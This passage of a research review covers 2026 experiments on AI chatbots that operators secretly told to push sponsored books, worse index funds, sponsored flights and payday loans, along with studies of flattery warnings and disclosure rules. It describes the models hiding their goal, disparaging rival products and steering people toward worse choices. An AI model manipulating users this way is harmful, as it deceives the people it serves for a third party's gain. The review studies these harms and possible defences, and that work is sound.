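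The timing makes this comparison slightly less reliable. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026 and the other three in January, so participants were not randomly assigned between, for example, the labelled version and the ordinary persuasion version. Recruitment was the same and the gap was only about two weeks, so the timing is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points, but it matters more for a difference of 6.

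All five models could persuade people to choose sponsored books. Under ordinary persuasion, the share who did ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each version had only about 80 people per model, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

### How the assistants sold books

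To find out what the assistants had done, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven sales tactics and had three other language models look for them in every book description. They counted a tactic only when all three agreed, and checked a sample against human judgements. These are the main differences in the ordinary persuasion version:

| Tactic | Difference in use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic language | 96 more often for sponsored books |
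| Saying the book suits this shopper's tastes | 65 more often for sponsored books |
| Praise that the catalogue can't confirm | 43 more often for sponsored books |
| Popularity as a reason to read | 33 more often for sponsored books |
| Clearly false praise | 3 more often for sponsored books |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 more often for other books |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | 42 more often for other books |

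Suppose someone asks for a tense thriller. The assistant might write four warm sentences about the sponsored book, call a rival "clever, if a little slow to start", and describe another only as a crime novel set in Norway. All of this could be true. As in the smaller experiments of 2024 and 2025, checking the assistant's facts would have caught very little of the steering.

Shoppers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the assistant added caveats about the rivals, described the rivals in less detail, or said that the sponsored book suited the shopper. The model compared conversations that used a tactic only in the sponsor's favour with those that used it equally for all books. The estimated chance of choosing a sponsored book was higher by about 21 percentage points for caveats, 19 for less detailed descriptions and 12 for personal fit. Enthusiasm showed no association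 with choosing a sponsored book, but almost every conversation contained it, so there was little to compare.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants persuaded people more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the analysis doesn't establish cause, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation.

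If a shopper wants a ghost story and the sponsored book is the only one among the five books, the assistant can truthfully say that it fits the request and the others don't, and the shopper would probably have chosen it anyway. If the sponsored book is a political memoir, the assistant can truthfully say less in its favor and the shopper is less interested. A good match could therefore produce both the tactics and the sale. Random sponsorship balances such matches between the versions of the assistant, but not between conversations with the same version. To test the tactics properly, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations contained caveats.

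The concealed version provides a partial check because the researchers controlled its instruction. When told to be subtle, the models nearly stopped giving rival books thinner descriptions (the difference fell from 42 points to 8) and appealed to personal taste about half as much. Sales of sponsored books fell by 20.5 points. Adjusting for the eleven tactics reduced the sales gap between the two versions to 8.8 points. This fits the idea that the tactics increased sales, although the instruction may have changed the conversations in other ways.

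### Who noticed, and who kept the book

The next table shows how many people reported bias, and how many kept their book when they could swap it for a dollar.

| Version | Reported any bias | Average detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Placement only | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
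| Label and warning | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

About 11% of people reported bias even when every description was neutral. They may have noticed the order of the books, but when asked which ones the system had favoured, they did little or no better than chance. The 14.6% for concealed persuasion is not significantly higher than this 11%. With ordinary persuasion, on average 80% of the books named by people who noticed bias were sponsored.

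The detection rate was much higher, at 61%, in Werner's experiment with two novels, but those participants knew in advance that the chatbot served a seller. Yet only 40% of the people who received a similar warning in the book-shopping trial reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to their opinion of the chatbot. Alternatively, some people may not have regarded openly announced promotion as bias, in which case the 40% understates how many knew about the promotion.

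The keep-or-cash results are harder to interpret. People who had heard a sales pitch kept their books at least as often as everyone else, and none of the differences was significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so most can't have wanted any of the books very badly. A small loss in how well the book suited them would be hard to detect among such people.

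Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept the book by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with placement only, and by a non-significant 1.2 points on the search page. With ordinary persuasion, 26 people gave up a book they had wanted to keep, about one in six of those who had kept one, and 5 people changed their minds in the other direction. Even then, 32.4% kept their book, almost the same as on the search page. (The researchers eventually paid people the price of the book because they couldn't deliver the e-books, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

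By this measure, steering did not leave people with books they valued less. But the trial could not have shown the harm that matters most in practice, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. A real seller may pay to promote a book that is overpriced or selling badly. Tastes also differ, so nobody else can say for certain that someone who passes over one novel and buys another chose wrongly.

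### Two funds, one always worse

An index fund copies the movements of a whole market, so two funds that follow the same index differ mainly in their fees. The choice between them therefore depends little on personal taste.

Take two invented funds. Fund A deducts £1 from every purchase and 3% of the total at the end. Fund B deducts £3 from every purchase and 1% at the end. For someone who invests £50 a month, each payment is worth, before any growth,

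fund A: (50 − 1) × 0.97 = £47.53

fund B: (50 − 3) × 0.99 = £46.53.

Growth multiplies both amounts by the same number, so A finishes ahead whether the market rises or falls. For someone who invests £200 a month, A leaves £193.03 and B leaves £195.03, so B always finishes ahead. The funds are equal at £100 a month, where both leave £96.03. B is a dominated option for smaller monthly investments, and A is for larger ones. Cautious and risk-seeking investors should therefore make the same choice, but few people could tell at a glance which fund that is.

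Greubel and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of choice. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of play money, worth 25p in real money. They decided how much to invest, then saw the two funds' fees. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The funds cost the same for an investment of about 67 units. Because investors had already fixed the amount, one fund was better for them before any advice began.

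Some investors received no advice. Others chatted with an assistant, running on GPT-5 mini, that was instructed to steer them subtly towards one of the funds, which the researchers picked at random. The assistant was given the amount each person was investing, had to keep each reply to three short sentences, and was not allowed to admit that it favoured a fund. When the researchers gave the model 1,000 examples and asked only for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so bad advice in the experiment came almost entirely from the instruction.

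These are the percentages of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, the figure was 63.7%.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 23.6 points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the other. The harmful version therefore won over 46% (29.3 ÷ 63.7) of the people who would otherwise have chosen well, and the helpful version won over 65% (23.6 ÷ 36.3) of those who would have chosen badly. The 46% is close to the book trial's 47% partly by coincidence, because the investors' comparison group had no adviser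 and the book shoppers' had a neutral one.

The no-advice group improves on Sabour's experiment, where the comparison was an assistant that tried to help. The fund results show that a chatbot told to promote the worse fund can lead people to choose worse than they would have on their own. Investors were still fairly satisfied with the neutrally presented chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, rating their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

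### What the mistake cost

Choosing the worse fund was clearly a mistake, but it cost little. For someone who invested all 100 units each time, the better fund left 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 units of each payment and the worse one left 98 × 0.91 = 89.18, a difference of 2 units before growth. Over six payments, at the index's average rate of growth, the difference comes to about 22 units, or less than 6p. An investor who suspected the chatbot therefore had little reason to spend five minutes checking its advice.

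A similar percentage loss on a pension would be a much larger sum, and people might take more care over the choice. They might also find it harder, since a real pension involves more than two fees. The trial shows that people will follow a chatbot to an option that can't be better for them, but it doesn't show how large the loss would have to be before they started to check.

Greubel and colleagues found that among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Among people who invested less, only 28.1% chose the better fund without advice. The larger investors scored higher on financial literacy, so the researchers question whether it is enough to protect people from biased advice.

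That conclusion may go too far. Without advice, 88% of the larger investors and 72% of the smaller ones chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice only for the larger investors. Greubel and colleagues mention that people may have used the lower percentage as a rule of thumb. If so, many of the larger investors chose correctly without comparing the total fees, and the chatbot persuaded them to abandon a lucky guess rather than a well-founded judgement.

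### The bank's chatbot and the adviser on commission

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that their choice could earn the bank a bonus, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. This knowledge made no detectable difference, whether the chatbot promoted the better or the worse fund, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make people more sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the result is compatible with anything from the disclosure protecting about 9 investors in 100 to it making things slightly worse.

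Knowing that an adviser has an interest gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them decide what to do. An investor who distrusted the bank's chatbot still had to work out which fund was better, with no other source of help. The labels in the book trial were more specific because they identified the promoted products, but most of the steering effect remained.

The lay human advisers worked under the same conditions as the bank's chatbot, with a £2.50 commission that investors knew about in general terms. The share of investors choosing the promoted fund was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with lay advisers when that was the better fund, and 13.6 points higher when it was the worse one. This may be partly because the chatbot understood the fees. More than a third of the investors without advice chose wrongly, and the lay advisers came from the same kind of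 population, so some of them probably promoted a fund they couldn't properly explain.

Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they promoted the better fund, 82.2% of investors chose it, compared with 88.6% for the chatbots, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, so it remains unclear whether the chatbots were better at selling than the professionals.

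The researchers tested the different kinds of advice one after another in April and May 2026, and the groups differed somewhat in makeup: 54% of the people with lay advisers came from Europe, compared with 37% of those without advice. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The most reliable comparison is within each group, because the researchers randomly assigned which fund the adviser promoted. The gap between people advised to choose one fund and people advised to choose the other was 52.8 points for the neutrally presented chatbot, 54.8 for the bank's chatbot and 31.3 for lay advisers.

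### Which biases were at work?

Neither trial varied authority, familiarity or fluency separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Some details still make certain explanations more or less likely.

Familiarity can't have been necessary for the chatbot to sway people. The two funds had invented names, which the researchers assigned at random, and the chatbot still swayed nearly half of the people it could have swayed. The books were popular titles, and many shoppers must have recognised some. Sponsorship was random, so familiar books were as likely to be sponsored as not, which rules out familiarity as the cause of the overall effect. Salvi and colleagues did not report whether the sales pitch worked better for books people had heard of.

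The evidence on fluency goes slightly against the simple theory that easier text is more persuasive. In the fund trial, human advisers persuaded fewer people than the chatbots did, even though their text was easier to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The formula is crude, however, and a well-organised explanation can feel easy despite its longer words. Length may also have helped the chatbots. They tended to write more than the human advisers, and in the book trial the descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations had also raised people's confidence.

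Chatbots and humans rarely appealed openly to authority in the fund trial, though a chatbot may seem expert without claiming to be. Chatbots talked about fees in 91% of conversations and humans in 81%. The evidence on confident language is mixed. Descriptions of sponsored books scored higher on a measure of confident wording, but so did the human fund advisers, who were less persuasive than the chatbots.

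The machine heuristic could explain why the bank's bonus made so little difference, since people who think software has no motives might not connect the bonus with the chatbot's advice. To test this, the trial would have needed human advisers without a commission. If disclosing a commission had damaged trust in people but not in chatbots, that would have been good evidence for the heuristic. But every human adviser had a commission, so there is no way to tell whether disclosing it mattered for them.

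Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. But this explains little, because a general persuasiveness score could reflect clarity, confidence, relevance or other qualities. GPT-5 mini was also rating its own writing, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave broadly similar results.

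### Chatbots with nothing to sell

If chatbots change people's choices mainly when they are instructed to sell, a trustworthy chatbot without that instruction should change them much less. The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues fits this prediction. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers (525 against 65 per conversation), offered more facts and gave reasons for its suggestions far more often. People trusted it more, but their donations to charity did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

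That result may also be due to participants having to say, before the conversation began, how much they planned to donate. This first figure strongly predicted the final one. The book shoppers and fund investors had not yet chosen when their conversations began. People without a plan may be much easier to steer than people who already have one, but neither of the large trials tested people who arrived with a favourite.

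*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared a steered AI, a non-steered AI and flip cards. In the finance task, people were more likely to commit money after talking to either AI than after using the cards, with no significant difference between the two AIs. The steered AI was better only at strengthening beliefs that people already held, so researchers who measured only those beliefs would have concluded that steering worked.

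So an AI can affect what people do with their money without being steered. Zac and Gal had similarly found that ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending on clothes. Plain chat had at most a small effect in the book trial, but that may depend on how neutral the assistant was. It repeated the catalogue's descriptions word for word, while commercial assistants write their own.

### What people do after a real recommendation

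Participants in the trials had to choose something within a few minutes, whereas ordinary users can ignore a recommendation, look elsewhere or forget about it. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed a panel of ordinary users who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Counting visits to a brand's website after an assistant mentions it is a misleading way to measure the mention's effect. Someone who asks how to reset a Garmin watch will see the brand's name in the reply and may then visit its website, but they already own the watch. Iannelli and Ai found that visits to a brand's site were already rising in the three days before an assistant mentioned it.

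They therefore concentrated on people who had not recently searched for the brand or visited its pages, and on replies that actually recommended it. They compared the seven days after the reply with the same person's behaviour in similar periods two, three and four weeks earlier:

| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier periods | After a recommendation | Rise (points) | Rise after a neutral mention (points) |
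|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Searches for competing brands that the same replies didn't mention rose by only 0.6 points, and each kind of visit rose by 0.3. This makes it unlikely that the results only reflect people shopping more that week. The recommendations weren't assigned at random, though, so other explanations are possible. For example, a friend's tip could lead someone both to ask an assistant about a Garmin watch and to search for one. When the assistant brought up a brand the user hadn't named, searches for it rose somewhat less, by 3.4 points.

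These effects are far smaller than those in the trials. By the same formula, a recommendation led about 4% of people to search for the brand and about 1% to visit a retailer's page for it. But these assistants had no known instruction to sell the brands, so the fairer comparison is with the placement-only assistant in the book trial, which also had a small effect. The panel would also have missed anyone who bought the product in a shop or used an app. Iannelli and Ai did not observe purchases. They work for Scrunch AI, an AI-marketing company that does not disclose the size of the panel.

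Hardly anyone reached a brand by clicking a link in the assistant's reply. People more often typed the brand's name into Google, so a company would usually record the visit as coming from the search engine. Searching also gives shoppers a chance to see prices, reviews and competing products before buying, a chance the book shoppers and fund investors did not have.

The panel also provides a rare test of familiarity outside the laboratory. Iannelli and Ai measured each brand's familiarity by visits to its Wikipedia page, and found no reliable link between this and the effect of a mention. The order in which the assistant named brands also mattered little, unlike the order of links on a search page. But they had deliberately chosen brands that most people would recognise. The result suggests that a famous brand gains about as much from a mention as a slightly less famous one, but it is little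 evidence about brands that shoppers have never heard of.

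## 2026: do labels, warnings and better questions protect users?

Most rules on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, on the assumption that people who know what an adviser stands to gain can allow for it. But in the two large trials of 2026, neither a "Sponsored" label nor a disclosure that a bank might earn a bonus clearly weakened the chatbot's influence. In some earlier experiments with human advisers, disclosure even hurt the people it was meant to protect.

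### When human advisers admit a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Advisers who had better information about the jar suggested a value. Some advisers earned whatever their guesser earned, while others earned money only if the guess was too high. Some advisers with this conflict of interest disclosed it in a handwritten note.

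*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest, and that guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Suppose a jar holds $10. Without disclosure, the adviser says $14 and the guesser settles on $13. With disclosure, the adviser says $18. The guesser is more sceptical and takes off $3 instead of $1, but the resulting guess of $15 is further from the true amount.

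Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found much the same when people guessed the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosing a conflict of interest made it more biased, apparently because they expected people to discount it, though a smaller group exaggerated less. People also judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

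A chatbot does not necessarily change its behaviour in this way. In the book trial, Salvi and colleagues found that the assistants used nearly the same sales tactics with the label and warning as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But a company required to disclose its sponsors could still do what the human advisers did by writing a more forceful operator instruction.

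Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls, A and B, with different prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot preferred it. Some advisers gained only if people chose B. When these advisers recommended B, 81% of people followed the advice if the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, compared with 52% if they were not told about it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more awkward about refusing it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They resisted bad advice better when they could choose in private or had time to think.

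People have less reason to worry about offending a chatbot, so this pressure should be weaker. It may not disappear if someone else benefits from the chatbot's advice. In the fund trial, another participant collected the bank's bonus, and some investors may have been glad to help them earn it.

Disclosure doesn't always backfire, but laboratory results are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the favourable results often come from experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. Someone who reads one synthesised answer has no second adviser. Even with one, people discounted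 the conflicted advice only when they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict and could see that the advice was biased.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in a preregistered experiment on political opinions. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK rated a policy, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. They used 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade.

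One group saw no label. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds before the conversation, which said they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group's card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their banner added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it could not exaggerate to compensate.

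| Disclosure | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added nothing. Almost 30% of the group without a label mistakenly remembered seeing one. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) similarly found that people could tell AI advice from expert advice by the writing alone.

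Disclosing the goal and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half. People who saw this disclosure argued against the chatbot more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they had not simply stopped listening.

Some of them may have changed their minds as much as everyone else but reported a smaller change to avoid seeming gullible. The card also combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The researchers had told every group that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so knowing that someone wanted to persuade them was not enough to produce the drop. The specific position, the method or the instruction to hide the goal must have added something.

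### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about an overly agreeable assistant in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

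The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings lowered how right people felt about the conflict by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but neither drop was statistically significant. People's willingness to repair the relationship barely changed.

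Ibrahim and colleagues fairly conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The warnings may still have reduced its influence slightly. The drop in how right people felt was almost as large as the significant 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, and its confidence intervals extend to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, above the 0.15 standard deviations that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about.

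A large benefit is unlikely. In Cheng's most realistic experiment, an agreeable chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they felt by about one point on a seven-point scale. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations would be only 0.3 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling the warnings did not change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. The banner warned that the chatbot *may* agree with users when they are wrong, so users could still believe it was agreeing with them because they were right.

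### Why only one disclosure clearly worked

The results look inconsistent until we compare what people learned in each experiment:

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions | It is an AI | None detected |
| Policy opinions | Its position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal | Cut by about half |
| Personal conflicts | It may agree with you when you are wrong | Small at most |
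| Books | It will promote some books, and which ones | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Index funds | The bank may earn a bonus, but not for which fund | None detected |

The gap between the policy and book results may also be smaller than it looks. In the book trial, the sales pitch raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over placement alone. The label and warning reduced that increase by 5.7 points, or 17%, but the confidence interval runs from a 44% cut to an 11% increase. In the policy experiment, disclosing the goal and instructions removed 54% of the effect, with an interval of roughly 35% to 73%. The two intervals overlap slightly, even before accounting for uncertainty in the size of the original effects.

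Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure works when it reveals what a chatbot is meant to do, not just what it is. This fits the failure of the AI labels, but it fits the book trial less well, because those shoppers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products and could see which ones. However, they had not read the operator's instruction to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" than the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the shoppers did not see the glowing descriptions as part of the promotion. The explanation after the experiment seems to have told them something new, since it put off about as many of them as it did shoppers who had received the sales pitch without labels.

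Timing is a less convincing explanation. Both the policy participants and the book shoppers got a warning before the conversation and reminders during it, but only the policy participants became clearly harder to persuade. The flattery warnings appeared only during the conversation, so warning those participants earlier might have worked better.

The kind of decision probably matters more. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a policy can go back to the opinion they held before the conversation. A book shopper has no earlier choice to go back to, and neither did the fund investors. Most of what the shopper knows about the rival books also comes from the same assistant. People discussing a personal conflict can return to their original view, but this doesn't help because the chatbot has been agreeing with that view all along.

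If this is right, disclosure mainly protects people who already have a sound opinion. The idea fits all four experiments, but none tested it directly, which researchers could do by asking shoppers to name a favourite before the chatbot starts selling.

The measures used could also explain part of the difference. A 100-point scale picks up partial doubt that a choice between books misses, because someone whose preference for the sponsored book drops from strong to mild will still choose it.

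### Asking for a comparison table

People without a second opinion can try to get a more useful answer from the assistant itself. *Just Ask for a Table*, from May 2026, tests this using the sponsored-flight experiment by Wu and colleagues. The researchers tested ten open models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model answered every version of the customer's request 100 times.

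The original finding held up. With an ordinary request, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had since updated the model.

In a further test, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded much more to the customer's wealth than to the booking site's commission. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

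The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. These are the shares of replies that still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added request, in brief | Open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
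| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models, asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, so the table may have added little. To find out what it contributes, researchers would have to request a table without giving a rule for choosing. Price was also an unusually good guide in this test, because the sponsored flight always cost more and had no real advantage. A buyer may gladly pay more for headphones with better sound, and sorting novels by price won't help a reader find the right one.

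The drop is more certain than the starting level. Other language models graded the replies, and three of them, grading the same set, put the open models' ordinary rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. All three put the rate after the table request below 2%. An early attempt at the replication produced an ordinary rate of only 4.7%, because the grading model used up its word limit on reasoning and often gave no verdict.

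With GPT-4o, an operator instruction to serve only the customer lowered the sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's table request lowered it to zero. But the sponsorship instruction was mild and left the decision to the model. In the book trial, the operator told the assistant to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored products, and the researchers did not test the customer requests against an instruction like that.

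The models were also given both flights. A real assistant may first choose which options to put in the table, and a neutral table would not have helped Zac and Gal's shoppers much if it listed only three expensive T-shirts.

### The user who does not ask

No human users took part in the flight tests, so they show how models respond to a careful request, not how many people would make one or what they would then buy. Suppose 10% of an open model's customers asked for the table. The overall rate of sponsored recommendations would be

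0.10 × 1.0% + 0.90 × 46.9% = 42.3%.

The customers who asked would be much better off, but the sponsor would lose less than a tenth of its recommendations.

*Just Ask for a Table* therefore recommends teaching the technique in schools and calls AI literacy the strongest remedy it measured. However, it measured the effect of making the request, not of teaching people to make it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. A lesson in one specific request might work better than general advice to be careful, but people would still have to remember to make the request when an answer already looked complete.

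According to the paper, price-comparison sites are also likely to limit how much extra sponsors can charge, as they do for air fares. That is plausible for flights, which are easy to compare. But these sites help only customers who check elsewhere before booking, and an assistant that sounds impartial gives customers little reason to check.

Better questions may help least when the stakes are high. In another part of the replication, the operator instructed the models to promote payday lenders, and the customer was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8%. The researchers counted any reply that mentioned a lender or this type of loan, even to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Most of these models are small or old, and Claude 4.5 Opus had almost never recommended the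 loans in the original test.

The researchers did not test the four customer requests in this case. They argue that someone who urgently needs money is in no position to compare offers, so protection has to come from the model's safety training.

### Audits and the law

Researchers from both large trials want protection that doesn't depend on the user. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, or having independent auditors check operator instructions. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Fabian Herweg, who worked on the fund trial, calls for a duty to align AI advice with customers' interests, backed by monitoring and audits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosures of a chatbot's goal need auditing too, because the company running the chatbot supplies them and could mislead people.

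Existing law covers part of the problem. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. That disclosure made no difference in the experiments. Article 5 bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only when they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The sale of one overpriced e-book would probably not meet that test. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more relevant, because it treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as misleading if this is likely to affect what the average consumer decides to buy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and in 2015 the Commission explained that these include advertisements whose format misleads people about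 their commercial nature. Both sets of consumer rules could apply to an assistant that secretly favours a sponsor, but they may offer less protection when the assistant labels the sponsored product and then disparages its rivals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose those people. Those rules do not currently cover chatbots.
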